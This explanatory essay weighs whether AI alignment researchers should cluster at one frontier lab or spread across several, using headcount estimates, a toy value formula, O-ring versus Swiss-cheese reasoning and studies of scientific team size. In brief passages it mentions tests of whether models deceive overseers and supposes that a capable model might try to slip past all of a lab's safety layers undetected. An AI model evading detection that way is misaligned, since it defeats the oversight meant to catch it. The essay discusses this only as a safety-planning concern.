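# Concentrating or spreading alignment researchers across frontier AI labs

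## Where alignment researchers work and what the question is

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend. An alignment researcher works full time on methods for doing this, or for detecting when a system behaves otherwise. Some work on interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations to find out how it reaches its answers. Others devise training methods, or build tests in which a model could deceive the people overseeing it. Safety staff are a wider group that also includes people who evaluate risks, write safety policy or run the safeguards on a product already in use.

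A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude) clearly qualify. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that grades AI companies on safety, covered those three and six others in the summer of 2026. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the six were Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. Whether these six count as frontier labs depends on how close to the highest capability a company's models must be.

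Alignment researchers are few, and a given number of them can work mostly at one or two labs (concentration) or be spread evenly across many (dispersion). The question is which arrangement does more good.

### How the debate began

The question is whether alignment researchers should concentrate at one frontier AI lab or spread across several. Mark Xu, a researcher at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, raised it on LessWrong, a public forum where people in the field debate. Xu's post, *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, compared Anthropic with Google DeepMind. The post probably dates from late 2024, since the replies mention Anthropic's position on SB 1047, a California AI bill that companies fought over that summer.

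Xu gave no headcount, but discussed why researchers might favor one lab over another. He thought the average safety researcher enjoys working at Anthropic more because its safety culture is stronger, and that this preference can pull people away from the split between labs that would do the most good. He had heard secondhand that many joined Anthropic without considering Google DeepMind. DeepMind had also just started a safety team in the San Francisco Bay Area, so researchers no longer had to choose Anthropic for its location. He thought DeepMind might well end up with the smartest models. He granted that safety work there involves more politics and bureaucracy and might be less productive as a result, but he doubted that a researcher's impact comes mostly from the research itself.

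Xu's argument gives reason to suspect a bias, and "might" is appropriately cautious. If people choose an employer partly for comfort, the resulting division is unlikely to be exactly the best one, but we can't tell from the argument how far off it is. Google DeepMind staff replied warmly and used their replies to recruit. Another commenter countered that strong researchers may gain a good deal from working side by side, that Anthropic probably gives its safety teams more compute (computing power to train, run and study models) per person, and that a smaller company is easier to influence. These claims were also guesses, as the commenter acknowledged about the compute.

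### Three decisions

Xu wrote of researchers as "allocated", but their allocation results from separate decisions by several kinds of people. An argument that is sound for one of these groups can be unsound for another.

A researcher choosing between job offers from two labs takes everyone else's place of work as given and needs to know how much difference one more person would make at each. She is called the marginal researcher, meaning one more person added to a lab, given who already works there and elsewhere. Her own skills and the manager she would get also matter a lot. Joe Carlsmith made a choice of this kind when he left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of safety work, to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. He explained his decision at length in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, which also gives his views on safety-minded people at frontier companies in general.

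Funders and training programmes face a different decision because they can influence dozens of careers at once. They do this by choosing whom to train, which labs to ask for mentors and where to pay for offices, though they cannot make a lab hire anyone. The value of sending someone to a lab changes as they send more people there, so advice that suits the first graduate may be wrong for the twentieth.

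Some division of researchers across labs would be best overall if someone could place everyone. Nobody has that power, but researchers can be "too heavily" concentrated only relative to some such benchmark. The benchmark leaves out the disruption of switching. Moving thirty people breaks up working teams and leaves projects unfinished, so a division that would be ideal if everyone were starting fresh may not be worth switching to.

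People easily confuse these decisions. Even if Anthropic has too many alignment researchers, a particular newcomer shouldn't necessarily turn it down, because her alternative may be a lab with no opening in her field. Similarly, a hundred people can each have good personal reasons for choosing the same employer and still leave the field badly distributed.

### Counting them

The most detailed public count of technical AI safety researchers is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which Stephen McAleese compiled as a volunteer and published in September 2025. He lists 70 organisations that do or did such research and estimates the number of full-time equivalents at each (two half-time people make one). His total is 604 across 67 active organisations, about double his figure for 2022. He estimates 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta.

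Those four labs together have 90 people, or 15 per cent of the total. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has 50 on the same list, more than any company, and METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, has 31. On these numbers, the question of how to divide researchers among labs concerns a fairly small part of the field. Xu similarly thought the choice between a lab and an outside organisation probably matters more than the choice between Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

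How concentrated are the 90? A standard way to put it in one number is to square each lab's share and add up the squares. Economists do this with market shares and call the sum the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. One divided by that sum is the effective number of labs:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

where s₁ is the first lab's share, and so on.

| Lab | Researchers | Share | Share squared |
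|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 44% | 0.198 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 33% | 0.111 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 17% | 0.028 |
| Meta | 5 | 6% | 0.003 |
| Total | 90 | 100% | 0.340 |

One divided by 0.340 is about 2.9, so the researchers are as concentrated as they would be if split evenly among 2.9 labs. The figure would be 1 if all 90 people worked at one company and 4 if they were split evenly across the four labs. Adding the five other companies from the Future of Life Institute's list, at zero researchers each, would leave the figure at 2.9, because a lab with no alignment researchers adds nothing to the sum. The maximum would rise from 4 to 9, however, so the distribution would look much more lopsided.

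The effective number measures how evenly researchers are divided among labs, regardless of which lab has them. If ten people moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind, the transfer Xu had in mind, Anthropic would go from 40 researchers to 30 and Google DeepMind from 30 to 40, and the effective number would not change. If the same ten moved to Meta instead, it would rise to 3.6. The measure is therefore of little help to someone who thinks one particular lab is short of researchers.

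The inputs are also rough estimates. McAleese says he looked at each organisation's team page and published work, and at LinkedIn, then made "an intuitive guess". For the big labs he relied on research agendas and output, and he counted only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. He acknowledged that he might be underestimating Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which had grown fast, and that his approach misses people who spend only some of their time on safety. His table omits xAI, Mistral and all Chinese companies.

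One reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had passed 40. If it had exactly 40, it would tie with Anthropic at 40 per cent each, and the effective number would still round to 2.9. Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had gone up with each revision and suggested that the current total might be too low by 50 to 100 per cent. That inference is shakier than it looks because McAleese changed his model between editions. The new model gives every organisation its present size from the day of its founding, which inflates the early years whether or not he had missed anybody. An undercount at the labs still seems likely, because a company's team pages and papers show only part of its staff.

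### Figures for 2026

Counts from 2025 go out of date quickly. Anthropic's workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to the company's stock-market filing as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). These are the firmest staffing figures for any of these labs, but they cover all employees, not just alignment researchers. Even so, after growing that fast, Anthropic very probably has more alignment researchers now than McAleese's figure of 40.

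The labs have released no comparable figures for safety staff, and they declined to provide any when the columnist Parmy Olson asked. For her Bloomberg column of 18 March 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, she turned to Glass.ai, a London firm that gathers business data from the web. It searched LinkedIn profiles, company sites and news articles for people doing safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. According to the version of the column published in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the firm found 373 such people among more than 11,000 employees, or roughly 3.4 per cent. Anthropic had 119 of them.

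That makes Anthropic's share of the four labs 32 per cent. On McAleese's numbers, with Meta left out and xAI at zero, it would be 47 per cent. Much of the gap must come from differences in who was counted. Glass.ai deliberately counted safety staff in the broad sense, including people who keep systems secure, people who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. Nobody can tell from its total how many are alignment researchers.

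OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, and again declined to supply better ones. Anthropic said that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose daily job is reducing risks from advanced AI, because all its key teams do safety work. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a larger number and could settle the matter by publishing one, but its complaint has some merit. Glass.ai included people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", though it could find only those whose safety work leaves some trace in public sources. Olson wrote in the Mint version that the count probably misses some relevant staff at each firm.

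How the other 254 people are split among the labs is much less certain. *Safety's rounding error*, a little-known website's summary of Olson's column, puts about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which would leave about 50 at Google DeepMind. The column as Mint printed it does not include this split, so these numbers deserve little weight. If they are right, though, OpenAI has by far the most safety staff, and any concentration at Anthropic is limited to alignment researchers in the narrow sense.

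The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Its survey includes nine questions under the heading "Safety Practices, Frameworks, and Teams", but the size of the safety staff is not a graded area. A high grade for Anthropic therefore isn't evidence of how many alignment researchers it employs.

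### The claim that most of the talent is at Anthropic

A much higher figure for Anthropic comes from a forum argument about effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible that has supplied many of the field's people and much of its money. One participant estimated that around 55 per cent of the movement's "talent-weighted" safety people now work at Anthropic. Talent-weighted means that researchers count for more if the estimator rates them highly. The participant offered the number as a guess, based on private spreadsheets built up over several years and conversations with others, and did not share the list or the weights. Another participant doubted the figure, especially if people in non-technical work are counted too.

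The forum estimate of 55 per cent is a share of a group that includes safety people working outside the labs, whereas the 44 per cent from McAleese's count is a share of four labs only. The comparable figure from McAleese is Anthropic's share of everyone on his list, which is 40 out of 604, or under 7 per cent, so the two estimates do not agree.

The weighting cannot by itself explain an eightfold difference. For 40 people to make up 55 per cent of the total against 564 others, each would have to count for as much as 17 people elsewhere, which is hard to believe as an average. Using Glass.ai's count of 119 people at Anthropic instead of McAleese's 40 lowers the necessary weight to about six, though this favours Anthropic because the broader count is applied to it alone. The weight falls further if many of the 564 have no tie to effective altruism. Excluding half of them, purely for illustration,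 lowers it to three, which someone who thinks Anthropic has hired most of the movement's best researchers might accept.

The two estimates differ mainly in whom they leave out. McAleese omits part-time contributors and several labs. This list of his also leaves out everyone in policy and governance, whom he counted separately at about 500. The forum estimate omits anyone outside effective altruism, which presumably excludes many academics and civil servants and an unknown number of people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also gives less weight to people the estimator considers less able.

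They also relate to different worries. The forum participant argued that if most of a movement's ablest safety people work for one company, the movement will tend to defer to that company's judgement. For that purpose, it makes sense to weight people by ability and ignore those outside the movement. It makes much less sense for judging whether Google DeepMind or Meta has enough people to study its own models, because an alignment researcher there does that work whether or not she has ever been involved in effective altruism.

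## How the value of one more researcher depends on where the others are

A lab with no alignment researchers has nobody to study its models, and the first few it hires can change that. The fortieth makes less difference to how the lab treats its models, but may get more research done because of her colleagues. A small formula shows how the balance between these opposing effects shifts with the number of researchers. Its figures are invented to illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates.

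### An illustration with sixty researchers

Suppose that 60 alignment researchers work at two labs, n₁ of them at the first and n₂ at the second. Score each possible split like this:

value = r × research + local use

research = (n₁^1.2 + n₂^1.2) / 60^1.2

local use = w₁ × n₁/(n₁ + 10) + w₂ × n₂/(n₂ + 10)

Research means findings that any lab can use. A team's output scales with its size to the power of 1.2, so people in bigger teams are more productive, and a team twice the size produces about 2.3 times as much. Dividing by 60^1.2 makes the total 1 when all sixty researchers work in one team.

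Local use means what researchers do for their own lab's models, such as testing them before release or persuading managers to delay a launch. It rises quickly as the lab adds its first researchers and then levels off. Ten researchers achieve half of the maximum, and thirty achieve three quarters. The weight w is how much a lab's models will matter to whether advanced AI turns out well. The two labs' weights add up to 1 and both start at 0.5.

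The remaining parameter, r, is the importance of shared research relative to local use. If r is 1, everything sixty people could discover together is worth as much as perfect local use at both labs.

| Split | Research | Local use | Value if r = 1 | Value if r = 2.5 | Value if r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/0 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.43 | 2.93 | 4.43 |
| 50/10 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 1.59 | 2.97 | 4.35 |
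| 30/30 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 1.62 | 2.93 | 4.23 |

Going from 60/0 to 30/30 reduces research by 13 per cent and raises local use by 75 per cent. Someone who puts a low weight on research should therefore prefer the even split, and someone who puts a high weight on it should want everyone together. 60/0 and 30/30 tie when r is about 2.5, but 50/10 beats both whenever r is between about 1.7 and 3. Ten people at the second lab are enough to capture much of the local benefit, while the fifty who stay together keep most of the advantage of a large team. However, at r = 2.5 the best and worst rows of the table differ by little more than one per cent, so the choice makes little difference to a person with that view.

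The formula also gives the value of one more researcher. With r still at 2.5 and all sixty researchers at the first lab, a newcomer adds 0.051 there and 0.064 at the empty lab. This advantage shrinks as newcomers join the empty lab, and from the seventh onwards they add more at the first lab. A training programme that sent twenty graduates to the empty lab would therefore send too many.

Xu's *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* recommends shifting labour between two research topics until one more unit of research in either reduces the risk by the same amount. Applied to labs, this rule works well when each extra person adds less than the one before, but it can mislead when people make each other more productive. At r = 2.5, the even split passes Xu's test because the labs are identical and one more person adds the same at each. Yet moving twenty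 people from one lab to the other raises the total from 2.93 to 2.97.

Suppose instead that a safety team achieves nothing inside its lab until it has 40 people, and that growing beyond 40 adds nothing more. Local use is then w for a lab with at least 40 researchers and zero for any other, so the entire local benefit comes from adding the fortieth researcher. Local use totals 0.5 for the 60/0 and 50/10 splits and zero for the even split, because neither lab reaches 40. The even split also has the least research of the three, so it ranks last whatever the value of r, and 60/0 always ranks first.

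This is the "critical mass" argument for concentration, and it depends heavily on where the threshold lies. If 30 people were enough, the even split would get the full 1.0 for local use, while 60/0 would still get only 0.5. With 80 researchers and a threshold of 40, an even split would also get the full 1.0. Believing in critical mass therefore doesn't support either arrangement without a rough estimate of how large it is.

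### What the assumptions stand for

The exponent of 1.2 represents the claim, made in reply to Xu, that strong researchers gain from working side by side. With equal weights and no threshold, the case for concentration depends entirely on that exponent being greater than 1. At exactly 1, total research is the same however researchers are divided, and an even split is best at every r. Below 1, spreading researchers out improves both research and local use. Studies of how scientific teams' output changes with their size are relevant here, though few concern anything like a frontier lab.

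The formula assumes that every researcher has the same compute. If one lab gives its safety teams much more per person, an alignment researcher could do better work there even if she gained nothing from her colleagues, and the research term would favour that lab in particular. The compute that labs give their safety teams is partly documented, and it could change faster than the teams do.

Adding the two labs' research together assumes that each lab can use the other's results. One reply to *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* defended work at Google DeepMind on this ground, arguing that if the research ends up published, its origin shouldn't count much against it. If every finding instead stays inside the company that made it, each lab's research benefits only its own models and should be multiplied by that lab's weight, w. With both weights at 0.5, this halves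 the research term, and at r = 2.5 the even split is then better. Evidence about which safety methods have passed from one lab to another therefore helps show how many people should work together.

The curve for local use, with its halfway point at ten people, represents influence inside a company. No one has measured such a curve. Cases in which safety staff changed a release, or failed to, may show whether influence grows smoothly or jumps at some size, or that headcount is the wrong quantity to measure. One participant in the thread under Xu's post thought the important factor was how close a company's leaders and staff are to a good enough safety culture. He judged Anthropic to be below that threshold but possibly able to cross it, and Google DeepMind too large and too far below it to fix. He was an outsider who had spent at least tens of hours trying to learn about and influence the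 culture of both companies, and he invited corrections about DeepMind. On his view, a researcher who wants influence should go to Anthropic even though it already has the most alignment researchers, because she might help it cross the threshold. Another participant warned that most people overestimate Anthropic's lead over DeepMind on safety, and cited international coordination as an area where DeepMind had done more thinking in public.

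No study can determine r, because it depends on how someone expects the safety problem to be solved, if at all. People will set it high if they expect a few general discoveries to solve most of the problem, and low if they expect the result to depend on whether each company tests its systems properly and acts on what it finds. Much of the disagreement in the original thread seems to be about r. Xu's doubts about how much impact comes through research imply a low r, whereas the commenter who defended centralisation thought that concerns about research productivity "probably dominate".

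The formula also treats researchers as interchangeable, although a lab may lack a particular specialist, and it leaves out the downsides of moving people who already have jobs. It counts every researcher at every lab as a benefit, so it excludes the risks that safety staff help a careless company look respectable, or that a field dependent on one employer stops criticising it. Those risks could outweigh differences of a few per cent in the table.

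### O-rings and Swiss cheese

Xu suspects that Anthropic's culture draws too many people there. A reader called kave questioned this, replying that whether the pull is a mistake depends on which model fits a lab's safety work, "O-ring" or "swiss-cheese". The reply did not explain these terms, but the distinction matters a lot to anyone choosing a lab.

In an O-ring process, one weak part ruins the whole. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, although nearly everything else on the craft worked. A lab with excellent alignment research might still fail because thieves stole its model or its executives overruled the test results. In the Swiss-cheese picture, layers of protection are like stacked slices of cheese, each with holes. A failure gets through only where the holes line up, so imperfect layers back each other up.

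A second invented example shows how much this matters. Safety at each of two labs has five parts, which fail independently of each other. Four of the parts each work 90 per cent of the time at the careful lab and 50 per cent of the time at the careless one. The fifth works 50 per cent of the time at both, and a new researcher can raise that to 90 per cent at whichever lab she joins.

If all five parts must work, the chance of success is the five probabilities multiplied together. Her improvement adds 26 percentage points at the careful lab (0.4 × 0.9⁴) and 2.5 points at the careless one (0.4 × 0.5⁴). If one working part is enough to stop a disaster, the chance of disaster is the five failure rates multiplied together. Her improvement then removes 2.5 points of risk at the careless lab (0.4 × 0.5⁴) and only 0.004 points at the careful one (0.4 × 0.1⁴).

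Under the O-ring view, good safety work is worth most where everything else is already good. Researchers drawn to the lab with the strongest culture may then be right to go there, and what Xu called a bias would be partly sound judgement. Under the Swiss-cheese view, an extra layer is worth most where there are few others, which favours Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI over Anthropic. kave added that people who lean towards the O-ring view might be less keen on working at any frontier lab. This follows because most of the parts are outside an alignment researcher's control, and if any of them is bad enough, her own work there is worth little.

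In the comments on Xu's post about research topics, one commenter argued that everything has bottlenecks and that work that doesn't address one is "approximately useless". Xu agreed that work on bottlenecks is better but doubted that anybody could identify them in advance in a field this uncertain. He argued that if the bottleneck could be in many places, work on any of them has some value, because it either removes a possible failure or provides evidence about where the real bottleneck is, and he linked to the Swiss-cheese model as a comparison. His argument applies at least partly to labs. Even a person who accepts the O-ring view may not know which lab has all its other parts in order, and the less she knows, the weaker her reason for going where most of the others are.

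People who plan safety work often favour layers of protection. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argued that AI safety will take defence in depth rather than one brilliant idea, with considerable work both before and after a model goes into use. Anthropic described a plan of this kind, the Bumpers approach, on its Alignment Science Blog. Researchers look for warning signs of misalignment in a model, go back to an earlier step if they find substantial ones, and repeat. The hope is that the signs disappear after fairly few rounds and that a model which no longer shows any is very likely to be aligned, though Anthropic said it was not certain of this.

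Both describe how safety ought to work, which is weaker evidence about how it does work. Layers help only if they tend to fail at different times. An executive in a hurry can weaken several at once by cutting short the tests, the outside review and the monitoring. A capable model that is trying to avoid detection might also look for a way past all of them. Technical checks at a lab with decent management probably behave more like Swiss cheese, while the company's decision to act on them is closer to an O-ring. If that is right, a researcher should first ask whether a lab's leaders would ever act on bad news. Among labs whose leaders would, she should prefer the one with fewer layers.

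The same distinction applies between labs, but with the opposite effect. If one careless company's model could cause a catastrophe by itself, the world is an O-ring process whose parts are the labs. Safety work then matters most at the weakest lab, provided that somebody there could improve it. If a single careful company could instead protect everyone, for example by showing its rivals a workable method or producing convincing evidence of danger, it makes more sense to build up that company. The participant who hoped that Anthropic might become "the one actually good scaling lab" was relying on something like this, though he admitted that he found it hard to say why having one would help. An O-ring process therefore favours concentrating researchers when its parts are inside one company, but spreading them out when its parts are the companies.

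### Forecasting which lab will matter

So far, the two labs have had equal weights. Suppose instead that one lab's models will matter four times as much as the other's, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

| Split | Local use if the larger team is at the lab that matters more | Local use if it is at the other lab |
|---|---|---|
| 60/0 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 50/10 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| 30/30 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With r at 2.5, somebody who knew which lab would matter more should put all sixty researchers there, for a total of 3.19, compared with 3.07 for a 50/10 split favoring that lab. If she picked the wrong lab, putting all sixty there would give 2.67, while a 50/10 split favoring it would give 2.87. The case for concentrating researchers at a particular lab therefore depends partly on a forecast that the lab will matter more.

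People in this debate made such forecasts in 2024, and the main ones have turned out badly so far. Xu expected that Google DeepMind might build the smartest models because it had talent and owned many computers. Anthropic rented its computers, and he pointed out that it could get into trouble if a provider such as Amazon decided to build a rival and stopped renting most of them out. *Hot take*, a much blunter forum post probably from May 2024, accused the AI safety movement of sectarianism and predicted that Anthropic would lose relevance, because it would probably never have as much compute as Google DeepMind or OpenAI. It added that investors valued Anthropic at about a fifth as much as OpenAI. In the comments, one participant expected Google to pull ahead of OpenAI sooner or later, at least until OpenAI finished Stargate, its giant data-centre project.

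By late September 2026 an Anthropic model led one of the best-known AI rankings, the Intelligence Index, which the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from its tests of AI models. *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 with a score of 58. Three weeks earlier, *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as tied for first at 53. Google did not lead on either date, but on 30 September it announced a new flagship model that could change the order again (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026).

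Xu's forecast was hedged and had no date, so later events could still prove it right. The prediction that Anthropic would lose relevance has failed by any ordinary reading. Its premise may have been sounder than its conclusion, since a lab can have less compute than its rivals and still produce a better model. Someone in the *Hot take* discussion made nearly that point at the time, arguing that if raw compute decided everything, Google should always have been ahead of OpenAI. Two or three forum posts are a poor sample of anyone's forecasting ability, but a researcher choosing between these companies in 2024 would have relied on this kind of forecast, and one who ruled out Anthropic because she expected it to fall behind would have made a mistake.

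It would also be a mistake to treat the September ranking as a forecast, because first place changed within that month. Such rankings cover only models that companies have made available for testing, so they can miss a stronger model that a company has kept internal. A company's w also depends on more than its rank. A third-place company with weak safeguards and hundreds of millions of users might matter more than the leader, and if several labs stay close together, their weights may never differ much.

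In the formula, local use is proportional to w, so only the average forecast of w matters. Someone who thinks either lab is equally likely to have the 0.8 should act as though both had 0.5. The first table covers that case, and 50/10 beats 60/0 there at r = 2.5. Uncertainty favours spreading because it brings the labs' expected weights closer together, and the first few people at a lab achieve more there than the last few at a crowded one. It doesn't justify an even split for someone who values shared research highly, and under the forty-person threshold, even someone who thinks the two labs equally likely to have the 0.8 should keep everyone together.

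Another reason to spread researchers out, which the formula omits, is that building a team takes time. If alignment researchers could change employers overnight, they could all work together at whichever lab was in the lead. But a new team has to hire people, get access to the lab's models and earn the trust of the engineers who train them. A lab that already has ten alignment researchers can expand that team when its models begin to matter more, while a lab with none has to build one, possibly when it is busiest. This is a reason to keep a small working group at each lab with a real chance of leading. It is a much weaker reason to send people to labs that will probably never lead, and no reason to send one person to a lab where a single researcher can do nothing.

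## Whether alignment researchers do better work in larger teams

In the illustration with sixty researchers, the case for gathering them at one lab depended on an exponent of 1.2, meaning that people get more done when they have more colleagues. The commenter on *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* who defended centralisation thought the gains might compound, because strong researchers can learn from each other and give each other feedback.

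Larger teams might help alignment researchers do better work. A colleague who has run a similar experiment can spot a flawed test before anyone spends a month on it. Newcomers learn which results to distrust by watching colleagues who have been misled before. In a large group, one person can work full time on tools for reading a model's internal computations that everyone else can use. Some projects also need more than five people.

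Against this, coordination gets harder as a group grows. Five people form 10 pairs who might need to talk, and forty people form 780. The most promising projects also tend to find takers first, which leaves later arrivals with weaker ones, and people who eat lunch together may come to share the same idea of what is worth trying. Duplicated work counts against both arrangements. Two people in a crowded lab may chase the same result, but two labs that keep their work secret may each spend a year building the same tool. (Some duplication is useful, since a second group that gets the same answer makes it more believable.)

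Studies of science can help weigh these effects if we distinguish between sharing an employer and sharing a project. Forty researchers at one company can work in eight teams of five, and five researchers at five universities can write a paper together. Evidence that small projects do well is therefore not evidence for dividing researchers among labs.

### Critical mass in British universities

Two physicists, Kenna and Berche, did the research closest to the question of how many people a lab needs. Their paper, *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (2010), uses the results of Britain's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, which graded the work of university research groups in every subject to help decide their funding. They gave each group a quality score based on the funding formula, which counted world-leading work seven times as much as work of international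 standing.

Their model starts from pairs of colleagues. The total strength S of a group of N people is

S = aN + ½bN(N − 1)

where a is what an average member contributes alone and b is the average benefit of a working link between two members. Quality is strength per person, S/N, so it rises in a straight line as the group grows. The rise can't continue for ever, because nobody can work closely with an unlimited number of people. Past some size the group breaks up into subgroups and the line becomes much flatter. Kenna and Berche fitted two straight lines to the scores in each subject and looked for the bend.

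Kenna and Berche defined critical mass as half the group size at which the bend occurs. If quality stops rising altogether after the bend, a newcomer to a large group adds only one person's work at the group's existing quality. A newcomer to a smaller group works at a lower quality, but she also slightly improves everyone else's work. Once the smaller group is above critical mass, this second effect is big enough that she adds more there than she would in the large group. Kenna and Berche concluded that funders should favour medium-sized groups, between critical mass and the bend, over large ones.

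In applied mathematics, the bend came at about 12.5 people, which gives a critical mass of about 6. Critical mass was about 13 in physics and 20 in medical sciences, but no more than 2 in pure mathematics, where people often work alone. For computer science, the subject closest to alignment research, three values fit the data almost equally well. Kenna and Berche took this as a sign that computer science is really several subjects with different ways of working. The table applies all three values to McAleese's 2025 estimates of alignment staff (40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta).

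| Critical mass | Size at the bend | Below critical mass | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 11.3 | Meta | none | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic |
| 16.3 | 32.5 | Meta, OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
| 24.6 | 49.1 | Meta, OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Anthropic | none |

The middle estimate implies that a new researcher would add most to research at Google DeepMind, as Xu suspected for other reasons. The highest implies that Anthropic still had room to grow before the benefit of extra colleagues declined. The margins of error are wide enough to put OpenAI on the other side of a threshold, and Anthropic very probably now has more than the 40 researchers counted. None of the three estimates supports an exponent of 1.2 at every team size. Increasing returns up to a few dozen people, then roughly proportional returns, would fit better.

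Larger size may not cause higher quality, since good groups attract money and applicants and may be large because they are good. Kenna and Berche replied that if this were the main reason, size and quality would keep rising together, with no bend. That seems hasty, since a university can stop expanding an excellent department for reasons of space or budget, and assessors may think better of a department they have heard of. According to *Academic research groups* (2015), a later defence of the same model, several analyses based on citation counts found no evidence of critical mass.

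### When colleagues disappear

A cleaner test would remove some researchers' colleagues for reasons unrelated to anyone's work. The Nazi government did this in 1933, when it expelled Jewish and "politically unreliable" scholars from German universities. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2008) followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all 33 German universities and technical universities from 1925 to 1938. The government dismissed 13 to 18 per cent of them within two years, depending on the subject. Some departments lost many scientists, including Albert Einstein and John von Neumann, and others lost none. Waldinger compared the publications of the scientists who stayed in each kind of department.

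He found no sign that losing colleagues made the remaining scientists less productive, however many a department had lost and however good they were. The same held for losing colleagues in the same specialism, such as theoretical physicists in one department. In the published version, *Peer effects in science* (2011), he reported that even very distinguished scientists had no effect on the output of those around them.

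In the 2008 draft, physicists who lost a coauthor of average quality became about 12.5 per cent less productive, and chemists about 16.5 per cent less. The decline came entirely from losing recent coauthors. Scientists who lost a very good coauthor also published less of the work they did without that person.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, used sudden deaths in a similar way. They identified 112 eminent American life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active, and 5,267 pairs of one of these stars and a coauthor on a medical school's faculty. They compared the coauthors' output before and after the death with that of matched scientists whose star collaborators had not died. The coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. With an average of 47 coauthors per star, the loss from each death equalled the output of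 two to four average coauthors.

The loss was greatest for people who worked on topics close to the star's. It was no greater for coauthors of stars with good connections to the main funding agency, which suggests that the survivors missed the star's ideas rather than the star's influence. Working near the star seems to have mattered less than working on similar topics. Azoulay and colleagues found no significant difference between recent collaborators and those from longer ago, whereas Waldinger found no effect for the latter. In both studies, good collaborators were valuable, but working in the same building as one was not enough to get the benefit.

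A third study seems at first to contradict this. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2012) extended the German data to 1980 and added Austria. Over the whole period, the departments that lost scientists published about a third less in leading journals than they otherwise would have. Departments that lost buildings to Allied bombing had recovered by 1961, but those that lost people were still behind in 1980. An effect lasting almost fifty years would be odd if scientists didn't make their neighbours more productive.

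Waldinger's explanation was hiring. Departments that had lost their best people kept recruiting weaker ones long after the dismissals. By the same reasoning, a lab with respected alignment researchers will find it easier to attract others. This benefits the lab more than the field, because the people one employer fails to attract usually do their research somewhere else. A researcher who hopes to draw others after her should therefore ask where those people would otherwise have worked.

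The evidence for concentration is stronger for beginners. In another abstract of *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger reported that the quality of a department's faculty mattered a great deal for its doctoral students, but not for its professors. He suggested that young researchers depend on nearby colleagues because they don't yet have contacts elsewhere. If alignment research works the same way, a new graduate has good reason to choose the lab with the best mentors, even if it is crowded. An experienced researcher would lose much less by moving to a lab with few colleagues, and the beginners there would gain someone to learn from.

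### Do small teams have newer ideas?

The worry about narrowing ideas has its own literature, and its best-known finding favours small teams. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. They wanted to tell work that opens a new direction from work that extends an old one, and they did so by looking at what later authors cite. If later papers cite a work but none of its references, it has displaced what came before. If they cite it together with its references, it has built on them. The disruption index D is

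D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite the work alone, B the number that cite both the work and at least one of its references, and R the number that cite only the references. It runs from −1 to 1.

Citations rose slightly with team size, but disruption fell with each additional member. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the 5 per cent most cited, and 72 per cent more likely to write one among the 5 per cent most disruptive. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist and allowed for topic, so it wasn't mainly that unusual people prefer to work alone. They published a larger version of the analysis in *Nature* as *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*,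 Evans said funders should act like venture capitalists and back "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts".

Other researchers have since disputed the index. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli reported that disruption rose with team size once they controlled for the length of a paper's reference list and the number of citations it received. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, reproduced that result but attributed it to counting only citations from a paper's first five years, because small teams' work tends to be cited later. When they ran the same model on older papers, with ten years or more of citations, disruption again fell with team size.

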